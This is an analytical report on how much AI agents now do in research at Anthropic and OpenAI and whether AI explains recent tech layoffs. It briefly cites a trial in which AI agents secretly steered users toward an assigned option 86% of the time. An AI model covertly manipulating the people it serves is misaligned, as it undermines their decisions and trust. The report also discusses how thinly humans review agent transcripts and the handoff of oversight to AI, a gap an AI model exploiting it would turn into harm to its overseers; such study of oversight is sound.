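Both later intervals include zero, so on their own the results don't show that AI saved time. METR nevertheless thought it likely that AI was helping programmers more than in early 2025, and that its new figures were too low. Some programmers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI saved the most time. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

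Companies report larger savings in their own examples. Google says its engineers and agents completed one complex code migration, which moves existing software to a new system, six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Migrations suit agents well because the old code already specifies what the new code must do. Google chose the example and reported the project's speed but not how many people or agents worked on it, so the saving in labour could be larger or smaller than sixfold.

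By 2026, AI had probably reduced the labour Anthropic's engineers spent per task by a factor nearer 3 or 4 than 45. The saving is smaller for the work that surrounds the code. Claude wrote over 90% of the code in September, but Anthropic said that month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026). The programmers' refusal to work without AI is good evidence that a company would lose output if it took the tools away, but not that it could do without the programmers.

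## Anthropic's index of the research work its model leads

Anthropic introduced the index behind its 26% figure on 17 September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it with figures on how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The index rates how far people still take part in many kinds of research and engineering tasks, while a code share covers only one kind of output.

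### How Anthropic built the index

Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records for July 2026, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into 542 task types, called nodes, at different levels of detail. The 378 nodes at the finest level cover about 40 sampled tasks each on average. Claude then looked into how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

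The AL0 to AL5 scale comes from Epoch AI, which had suggested sorting companies' logs of internal AI use into categories such as "deciding what experiment to run next". The examples below are invented, and all concern the same job of building a filter that removes spam from a model's training text.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI involvement | A researcher writes and tests the filter alone |
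| AL1 and AL2 | AI assists, to a lesser or greater degree | The researcher writes the filter and asks AI to fix a bug, or to draft one part |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close direction; people make the choices and put the pieces together | AI writes the filter and its tests; the researcher decides what counts as spam and joins the parts |
| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; people supervise, correct and approve | The researcher asks for a spam filter, looks at the results and approves it |
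| AL5 | Full autonomy | AI finds spam in the data, builds a filter and puts it to use without anyone's involvement |

In August 2026, 26% of the measured work was at "AI leads", up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at "AI collaborates" or above, and none was fully autonomous. Between 64% and 74% was therefore at "AI collaborates" (AL3), where people still direct the AI closely. Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time that month, or roughly six for each of its employees.

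The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how much the work changed. A task counts towards the 26% only once it crosses the line between AL3 and AL4. Suppose that line was at 75% of a task's steps, and AI did 70% of the steps in a large group of tasks in February and 80% in August. The whole group would have crossed the line at once. Growth could slow just as suddenly if the remaining tasks are far from the line.

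### How far to trust the 26%

The obvious difficulty is that Claude is rating its own maker's reliance on Claude. Anthropic also had reasons to welcome a high number, since it sells the model and its chief executive was calling for a slowdown on the grounds that AI was increasingly building its successors. Neither point shows that the ratings are wrong, but even honest mistakes would matter. If the grader wrongly moves a tenth of AL3 tasks up to AL4 and a tenth of AL4 tasks down to AL3, and 90% of the work is at those two levels, the true AL4 share *x* satisfies

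$$0.9x+0.1(90-x)=26$$

which gives about 21%. The February result is some reassurance here. A grader that promoted a tenth of AL3 tasks would have reported more than 1% at AL4 that month, unless less than a tenth of the work was at AL3. This assumes that Anthropic used the same grader and method for both months.

Anthropic seems not to have published a comparison of the grader's ratings with its staff's ratings. Such a comparison would need to focus on the distinction between AL3 and AL4, because a grader that always answered "AL3" would be right about two-thirds of the time. Human ratings also have problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the number of people asked, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and the difficulty of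 getting calibrated answers to such questions.

It is also unclear how Anthropic weights the tasks. In a hypothetical month, AI leads 26 of 100 tasks. People and AI share another 70, each of which would take a person ten hours without AI, and people do the last four almost alone, at 50 hours each.

| How the share is calculated | Share led by AI |
|---|---|
| Every task counts equally | 26% |
| By hours without AI, if each AI-led task is a two-hour fix | 5% |
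| By hours without AI, if each AI-led task is a 40-hour migration | 54% |

Weighting each of the 378 narrowest categories equally would produce another figure, because a category with four recorded tasks would count as much as one with 400. None of these methods accounts for importance, even though one of the four tasks might be deciding what to research for the next six months.

The sample includes only work that left a record, so it may miss times when a researcher thinks through a puzzling result or settles a question with a colleague. If such unrecorded work makes up a fifth of the total and AI leads none of it, the 26% falls to 21%. The sample may also undercount work that AI does alone, since people have little reason to write about a task that runs without them. This may partly explain the finding that nothing was fully autonomous.

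The share can also rise without reducing anyone's workload, if agents lead tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic's staff estimated that about a quarter of the work they did with Claude in 2025 would not otherwise have been done.

For replaceability, the distribution of AI-led tasks matters more than their number. If AI led a quarter of the tasks in every project, every project would stall without its researchers. If it led all the tasks in one project in four, those projects might continue with just one person to approve the results. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to publish automation levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every step. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels.

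Some outside criticism concerns how people use the figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) discusses it alongside a prediction, from an unnamed contact at Anthropic, that AI would surpass human researchers within nine months. The index can't support or refute that prediction, because it describes AI's role in the company's work and doesn't compare AI's results with a person's, as EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) points out. AI might lead a task that a researcher would do better because AI is cheaper or the researcher is busy.

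Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and says that comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent checks. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

### Doing, reviewing and deciding

At AL4 a person still makes the request, watches the work and approves the result, so the hours people spend on a task are only part of what they contribute. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research divide AI R&D into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They call the transfer of all three to AI agents a "handoff". It would be complete when agents developed their own successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorisation. Pistillo and colleagues say AI companies expect this in 2027 or 2028.

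They think AI now does almost all of the hands-on work. Besides writing most of the code, it generates and filters training data and supplies the reward signal, which tells a model during training how good its answers are. They therefore object to relying on code share and agent-workdays, because any ratio of AI activity to human activity is now so high that it gives little idea of what the people were needed for. In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, for example, about 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, which would take a person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time.

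They recommend using the automation levels, which their objection did not cover. But the share of work at "AI collaborates" or above is already over 90%, so it has little room to rise, while the 26% figure has much more.

People review very little of what agents do for signs of harmful behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50. Since the flags amount to one or two in every thousand transcripts, there must be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people read at most

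$$\frac{50}{50{,}000{,}000}=0.0001\%$$

of them. This is a count of safety reviews only. An engineer who looks over an agent's results before using them is also reviewing, and by definition people do this for all work at AL4. Code review takes people long enough to hold up the company's work, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reported in June, so they must be checking far more than a ten-thousandth of one per cent of it. There seems to be no public figure for how many hours staff spend on this kind of review, although it may now be a large part of their work.

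Pistillo and colleagues find that companies have handed over decision-making less than any other function. They split it into setting direction (choosing research questions and experiments) and authorising major steps (such as an expensive training run or a model release). People still set the higher-level direction. Consequential go/no-go decisions remain with senior staff, such as chief executives, chief scientists, the officers responsible for safety policies, and safety committees.

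Agents are starting to make some of the smaller decisions. In one Anthropic project, they designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was setting the direction. Pistillo and colleagues also take the rise to 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, including safety assessments and deployment. The index is weak evidence for that, because an AI that leads a task makes only the detailed choices within it, and a person still sets the goal and approves the result.

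Who makes these decisions affects how much leverage staff have. If agents do the work and the chief executive and a few senior colleagues authorise it, people are still in control, but most staff are not among them. An engineer who once could have refused to build something would have much less work to refuse. Researchers who choose their own questions keep more influence, since the company would lose their judgement as well as their labour if they left.

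Some human decisions may also add little. In one trial that the paper cites, AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers some deliberately flawed proposals and measuring how many they reject. This would also be a useful test of whether the decision-makers could be replaced. A company whose approvers reject nine in ten bad proposals would make far more mistakes without them, while one whose approvers reject none could remove them without changing its decisions.

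Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. This figure measures Claude's time, so it doesn't show how much work people still do. One session might run for a minute, wait three minutes in a queue and then get a minute of an engineer's attention. Another might run for an hour and sit idle for most of the next four, until the engineer returns from meetings and spends two minutes typing instructions. Both wait 80% of the time, but the second needs only a thirtieth as much human work for each minute that Claude runs.

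The figure is better evidence of how much the company would gain by removing people from the process. If a session never had to wait, it could do up to five times as much in a day. Whether the result would be as good depends on what the engineer contributes in those two minutes. Little is lost if the engineer would only have typed "yes, continue", but an engineer who notices that the experiment is testing the wrong thing could save a week.

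### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead assesses how much faster the company's models are improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

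METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

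AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's finding. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Progress on messier work could be slower.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other causes were important in late 2025. From these two numbers one can estimate what Anthropic would lose without AI. If the old rate is 1 and the current rate is 2, AI is responsible for 0.8 of the increase. Taking away that help would reduce the pace of progress by

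$$\frac{0.8\times(2-1)}{2}=40\%$$

The loss would be 18% if the current rate is 1.3 and 53% if it is 3. These figures are probably somewhat low, because AI was already helping a little during the earlier period.

Removing the researchers would almost certainly slow research more than removing the AI. Globaia, summarising the assessment, says the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic therefore does not seem to have reached what Ajeya Cotra calls parity, the point at which losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people. This conclusion about replaceability is stronger than any that can be drawn from the 26%, though it combines METR's guess with a judgement about what AI could do alone.

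There is a little direct evidence on what agents can do without people. In a July 2026 note, METR compared agents with human contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It measured an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people for the same money below that budget, and less above it. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour.

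The agents' horizons ranged from zero to $3,000, although METR spent more than $10,000 on the runs. At the top of the range, an agent matched about 20 hours of a person's work before it became the worse choice. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, and newer models have replaced the two best performers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the range is probably too low for today's agents. These limited horizons help explain how AI can lead many separate tasks while a long research effort still depends on people.

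The same note mentions a survey in which four of 18 respondents thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

Anthropic's workforce grew about 2.6-fold in the year to September 2026, while its models improved about 1.9 times as fast as before. If the research staff grew as quickly as the whole company, each unit of measured progress took more human work than it had a year earlier, even with AI's help. Further progress may be harder, so this would not show that AI made researchers less productive. METR had also seen the internal headcount data when it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

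Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

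Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Pistillo and colleagues write that a planned check of how much computing power the company devotes to safety also dropped out partway through the assessment.

METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and confidential accounts. In its public risk report in August, the company put the gain in research speed from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version, which METR also read, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

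METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers of the public report could not have known how close Anthropic's own estimate was to 2.

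## OpenAI's figures on agent work in its research organisation

OpenAI measures how long its agents run, what their use would cost at list prices and how often they finish a task without help, whereas Anthropic rates how much of each task AI does. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on 6 September 2026 and a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November.

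| Measure | Earlier figure | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Agent use per day, median researcher | Over $600 (mid-August) | About $2,400 |
| Agent use per day, 90th percentile | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | About $23,000 |
| Tasks of two to four hours finished without help | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours finished without help | 13% (March) | 35% |

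In the September report, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including some people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Its records cover most but not all of researchers' use of coding agents, so the August usage figures are probably slightly too low.

### How long the agents run

Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this equals 24.8 hours per eight-hour human workday, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. That is roughly equivalent to each researcher having one agent running around the clock. The total includes subagents, which other agents start to handle parts of their tasks.

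The November figure of 5.7 is almost certainly the new ratio of agent work to human work, though at least one press account took it to be the growth in agent use since May. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher and separately reports elevenfold growth. Apollo Research also reads 5.7 as a ratio. Dividing 5.7 by 11 gives a starting level of about 0.5, which fits OpenAI's statement that people worked more hours than agents ran until about June.

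The two ratios may not be exactly comparable, because the first is per workday of human labour and the second is per researcher per day. If the second average includes weekends and most people work five days a week, agents ran for about eight agent-workdays per human workday.

OpenAI calls this running time "effort" and uses the same word in *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can do with AI. Popular AI (2026) objects in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the 3.1 figure does not count discoveries, successful experiments or improvements to models, so it does not show that research has become three times faster. A hypothetical day for one researcher's agents shows how much running time and useful work can differ.

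| What the agents do | Running time | Time the researcher would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a training run overnight | 12 hours | 0.5 hours, in occasional checks |
| Make five attempts at one bug, four of which the researcher discards | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Analyse the results of an experiment | 2.8 hours | 6 hours |
| Total | 24.8 hours | 10.5 hours |

These agents save at most 10.5 hours of work, and less after subtracting the time the researcher spends reading their output. The ratio can also fall when agents improve. A new model that did the same work twice as fast would lower it from 3.1 to 1.55 unless researchers gave the model more to do.

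The ratio shows that researchers have reorganised their working day around agents. For more than two-thirds of them, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI. The September report counts subagents towards those peaks, so a researcher can reach four with a single request.

### What the agents cost beside the staff

The median researcher's agent use quadrupled between mid-August and October, from over $600 a day to about $2,400. Over roughly the same period, the 90th percentile, the level that a tenth of researchers exceed, rose from over $7,000 to about $23,000. Udinmwen (2026) also reports the $23,000 figure in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fitted growth rates to OpenAI's data. The monthly doubling it found matches the median's quadrupling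 in two months.

Agent running time grew about 1.8-fold while spending grew three- or fourfold, so an hour of agent time seems to have come to cost about twice as much at list prices. Researchers may have moved to more expensive models, or the models may have produced more text per hour. Either change may or may not have made each hour more useful.

At list price, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day, or $552,000 over a year of 230 working days. Many OpenAI researchers probably cost the company far more than that. Ingham reported that staff at OpenAI's British subsidiary cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, or about $3 million, which is roughly $13,000 per working day. The median researcher's agents would add about 18% to that average cost, and those of a researcher at the 90th percentile would add about 177%.

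The median also understates the total, because use is so uneven. A tenth of researchers use at least $23,000 a day, and another 40% use at least $2,400. Even if everyone else used nothing, the average would be at least

$$0.1\times \$23{,}000+0.4\times \$2{,}400=\$3{,}260$$

The heaviest tenth of users account for $2,300 of that. Cutting the agent bill would therefore mostly affect a small group of people. The spending data don't show whether their work is worth ten times as much computing as a typical colleague's.

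OpenAI pays only for the computing its agents use, which presumably costs less than its list prices. But when computing power is scarce, an agent takes capacity that could have served a customer or run an experiment, and the list price is then a fair guide to the revenue the company gives up. Extra agent use costs the researchers themselves little or nothing, so they have reason to start an agent on anything that might help. The growth in spending is therefore weak evidence of how much they need the help.

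### How often agents succeed without help

Success rates are better evidence about labour than running time is, because they concern finished tasks. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task that researchers gave to agents would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in the last six months of data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

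The November report found that in October agents finished 46% of delegated tasks of two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to about 25% for inference coding, or writing the software that runs a finished model.

Doubling the success rate makes many more tasks worth handing over. Say a task would take the researcher *T* hours, an agent completes it with probability *p*, and writing the request and checking the result take *c* hours. If the researcher has to do the task after every failure, delegating saves on average

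$$pT-c$$

hours. For a three-hour task at the March rate, it pays only if *c* is below about 41 minutes. At the October rate the limit is 83 minutes. Since agents that fail alone may still succeed with a little help, the true limits are higher. This may partly explain why agent use grew so fast over the same months.

It also explains that the success rates are biased because people hand over the tasks they expect to go well. For example, agents that never improve might complete 75% of easy three-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 20% of the tasks people delegate are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If people learn what the agents are good at and raise the easy share to 55%, the rate becomes 46%, as in OpenAI's data. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks did change, so better models and better choices of task could both have contributed to the rise.

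A shift between kinds of work cannot fully explain the rise in the success rate if the 25% for inference coding is the lowest rate and applies to tasks of this length. A researcher who delegated only inference coding in October would still have seen 25% of tasks succeed, compared with 23% for all work in March. Either the agents improved or people chose easier tasks within each kind of work. The agents very probably improved, since the models released over those months also did much better on outside tests.

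The success rate can also understate how much an agent has improved. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time. If people give a better agent harder work, its success rate can stay flat while it becomes much more useful.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably overstates the agents' success, because success is hardest to judge in open-ended research. If the November report also left them out, and they made up a fifth of all tasks and all failed, the 46% figure would fall to 37%. The figures also exclude tasks that nobody delegates. If researchers gave agents half of their two- to four-hour tasks, the agents would be completing 23% of all such tasks alone, and the delegated half might not include the decisions on which the rest depended.

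OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that finishes 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks alone can meet that definition, because the definition does not require it to complete tasks reliably. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

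### More code, but hardly more experiments

Grendel1209 (2026) estimates in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a LessWrong post about the November report's charts, that lines of code changed per contributor rose about eightfold. But experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, even though researchers were using far more tokens. Grendel1209 doubts that lines of code track productivity closely, and the nearly flat experiment count is a good reason to.

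OpenAI's September figures showed that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The number had risen along with the use of Codex, which suggested that the agents were helping, but OpenAI pointed out that its computing power had also grown a great deal.

A shortage of computing would explain why experiments per person then stopped rising while the amount of code kept growing. If OpenAI had enough chips for 1,000 experiments a week and 500 people to run them, each person could run an average of two, however quickly agents wrote the code. Hiring another 100 people would lower that average to about 1.7. OpenAI was planning to nearly double its staff in 2026, so hiring may be holding down the number of experiments per person.

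The September report includes a small piece of evidence for such a shortage. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computing environments because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for it.

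If computing power limits OpenAI's research, people and agents matter less for the number of experiments and more for their quality. An agent that halves the time needed to set up an experiment adds little when the chips are already busy, but a researcher who can tell which of ten proposed experiments is worth running could make the same chips several times as productive. OpenAI might then need fewer people to set up experiments while depending more on those who choose them well.

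Grendel1209 cites the November data as a reason to doubt METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so similar help from AI should have produced a similar acceleration at OpenAI. The comparison is fair, but experiment counts are a weak test of METR's finding because better experiments can make models' scores rise faster even if the number of experiments stays the same.

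### The work people still do

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by kind of work, using Epoch AI's classification of AI research. In January, most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

That fraction may understate the agents' part in planning, because OpenAI measured it in tokens. A recommendation to switch research directions might take 300 words, while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI says people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

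The researchers' own accounts are more mixed. According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", or careless machine-made work. They said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of a model's training, for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

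The change between the two models matters more for staff dependence than another doubling of running time would. If agents begin to supply ideas as well as code, they are taking over work that made individual researchers hard to replace. The evidence so far is a few recollections about one model, and "helped to generate" could mean anything from proposing an idea to testing a hundred variations on a person's idea.

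Agents have already replaced some of the human help that OpenAI researchers used to get when experiments went wrong. Several teams held office hours for this, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions so that its members could improve other systems. Posts in one of the main support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel that took up the questions. This is better evidence that agents can replace staff than a success rate is, because people withdrew a service and their colleagues apparently managed without it. Support staff also lose leverage, because a team that researchers no longer need has lost most of its power to hold up their work.

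### If the agents stopped, or the researchers left

OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. For a team of ten, that would mean having six people with agents instead of ten without them.

How much output such a team would lose without agents depends on how output grows with staff. If output is proportional to *N* to the power *α*, where *N* is the number of people, the loss is

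$$1-0.6^{\alpha}$$

With *α* at 1, twice as many people produce twice as much, and the team would lose 40% of its output. This equals the rough estimate for Anthropic from METR's figures, but both involve so much guesswork that the match may be a coincidence. If people compete for the same chips, extra staff add less, and with *α* at 0.5 the loss would be 23%.

These figures estimate what respondents believe, and the programmers METR studied were badly wrong about how much time AI saved them. Respondents may also have imagined giving up their least productive colleagues, which would make the loss smaller. If they imagined falling back on older agents, having no agents at all would be a bigger loss than they estimated. The damage could be greater at first than after a few months. Contributors now change about eight times as much code as before, much of it presumably written by agents. Without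 agents, people who had never read that code would have to maintain it.

The survey is less informative about the effect of losing the researchers. At least half of the respondents would not give up more than 40% of their team. If agents had reached Cotra's parity and mattered more to research than people did, a team that cared only about output would give up all its members. OpenAI's staff evidently do not think agents are near that point. Their answers do not show whether agents alone would produce 30% of current output or none.

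Nor does the 46% success rate, because a person chose and described each of those tasks. If a project consists of three such tasks, each dependent on the one before, and agents complete each task 46% of the time, they finish the project about 10% of the time. If they could recognise their own failures and try each task up to three times, with independent chances of success, the figure would rise to about 60%. In practice, an agent that fails once is likely to fail again for the same reason, so 60% is too high. The gap comes from the ability to judge results, which is where OpenAI's researchers find agents weakest.

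OpenAI could use its records from a long public holiday to measure directly how long agents keep working without people. It could count how many agents were still running one, three and seven days after the last human message, and check how much of their work researchers kept when they came back. A week would be too short to show whether agents can choose a good research direction.

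## Layoffs at the large companies that build AI models

In January 2026 Meta's leaders drew up a plan for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, which would let some teams shrink by as much as 60%. In May the company laid off a tenth of its staff, but it dropped its plans for a second round in November. Layoffs come closer to testing whether AI can replace staff than code shares or agent-workdays do, because people actually leave. But companies also cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

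### The cuts and the headcounts

Microsoft eliminated more than 15,000 jobs in the first seven months of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2026, its chief people officer, Coleman, announced about 4,800 more job cuts in *The latest in our company transformation*. *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Mistakes During Meta's AI Restructuring* (Ziyauddin, 2026) reports 8,000 layoffs and 7,000 role changes in Meta's 2026 restructuring. The table adds the main cuts that Meta, Amazon, Google and xAI announced or the press reported.

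| Company and date | Jobs cut | Who lost them | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 and 2025 | Over 1,000 in January 2024, then hundreds at a time | Hardware, engineering and other teams | Efficiency and changed priorities |
| Meta, February 2025 | About 3,600 (5%) | Staff with low performance ratings | Performance |
| Microsoft, January to July 2025 | Over 15,000 (7%) | Many teams, including engineering and gaming | Fewer layers of management, a changing market |
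| xAI, September 2025 | About 500 | General data annotators | A shift to specialist annotators |
| Meta, October 2025 | About 600 | Its own AI unit | Faster decisions |
| Amazon, October 2025 and January 2026 | About 30,000 | Corporate staff | Fewer layers, company culture |
| Meta, May 2026 | About 8,000 (10%) | The whole company | Lower costs, redesigned teams |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | About 4,800 (2.1%) | Mostly sales, consulting and Xbox | Changed priorities, weak results at Xbox |

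Company reports show how much hiring offset these cuts. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and the others' end in December. Alphabet is Google's parent company.

| Employees | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 67,300 | 74,100 | 78,900 |
| Microsoft | 221,000 | 228,000 | 228,000 |
| Alphabet | 182,500 | 183,300 | 190,800 |
| Amazon | 1,525,000 | 1,556,000 | 1,576,000 |

None of the four had fewer employees at the end of 2025 than two years earlier. When Meta dismissed its low-rated staff in February 2025, it said it would refill their jobs, and it ended the year with about 4,800 more employees than it started with. Most of Amazon's employees work in warehouses and delivery, so its total headcount is a poor measure of its office jobs. The 30,000 corporate jobs it cut were about 9% of its roughly 350,000 corporate staff but less than 2% of its whole workforce.

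Meta and Microsoft shrank in 2026. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta had 66,775 employees on 30 September, 15% fewer than a year before. The 8,000 layoffs in May account for only about two-thirds of that drop of nearly 12,000. Meta also cut about 1,500 jobs in its virtual-reality division in January, and it evidently did not replace some other employees who left. The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) reports that Meta's plan included closing open positions and pushing out people it considered poor performers.

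Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) gives a headcount of 223,000 at the end of June. GeekWire (2026) notes that headcount had fallen over the year for the first time since 2016. The figure predates the 4,800 job cuts of July 2026 and the departure of thousands of US employees under a voluntary retirement programme, so the total has probably fallen below 218,000 unless Microsoft has hired enough people to replace them.

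### What four explanations predict

There are four common explanations for these cuts, and they lead to different predictions. AI may be doing the work, the company may be moving money from wages to data centres, it may have hired too many people earlier, or it may be reorganising its teams.

| Explanation | Which jobs go | What happens afterwards | Spending on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | Those whose tasks AI does well | The jobs stay unfilled and output holds up | Rises, partly for internal use |
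| Money moves to data centres | Costly jobs that the company can postpone or drop | The jobs stay unfilled and some work slows or stops | Rises sharply |
| Reversal of over-hiring | Those in teams that grew fastest, often from 2020 to 2022 | Headcount settles lower and output holds up | No particular change |
| Reorganisation | Managers, or staff on products with a lower priority | The company hires people for different jobs | No particular change |

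All five companies raised their spending on computing throughout the period for their own reasons, so that spending does little to distinguish between these explanations. Unfilled jobs are also ambiguous, since they would be expected under three of the four explanations. The most useful evidence is what happened to the work in the teams that shrank, and some of that evidence is public for Meta.

### Meta's plan for smaller teams

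Meta called its plan Project OT, for Organisation Transformation. Executives had visited start-ups in Asia organised around AI, and wanted to replace teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, according to *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Politis' summary of the Reuters investigation. Each pod member would have the generic title "builder", and one head would oversee 30 to 50 builders. By June at least 11 units had adopted the structure.

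If a company removes a share *c* of a team and wants the same output, each remaining person must produce

$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

times as much. A 10% cut requires a gain of about 11% per person, while a 60% cut requires people to produce 2.5 times as much.

Meta's internal data on what AI had achieved did not support a cut of 60%. Code changes to its internal platforms rose 220% in a year, but changes that reached users rose only 36%. If the number of people building products stayed the same that year, output per person rose 36%, enough to offset a cut of about 26%. If the number had already fallen by 10%, output per person rose 51%, enough to offset a cut of about a third. These estimates are rough because some changes matter far more than others. They suggest that AI could have made up for a 10% cut but not a 60% one.

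The effects on individual teams fit this fairly well. Some teams lost 30% to 40% of their people and struggled with their workloads, according to Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. To maintain their team's previous output, each remaining person would have had to produce 43% to 67% more. Losing particular people also did damage. Meta moved 20% to 30% of the engineers on its infrastructure and product teams to labelling data for AI training, including some who were the only ones who knew a system well.

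Major technical and security incidents rose 40% from the previous year and the time staff spent resolving them rose 70%, so the average incident took about 21% more time. Lost expertise or unfamiliar AI-written code could explain this. The number of incidents per change that reached users hardly increased. In one of the worst incidents, in June, hackers exploited a new AI support tool to take over well-known Instagram accounts, including a dormant Obama White House page.

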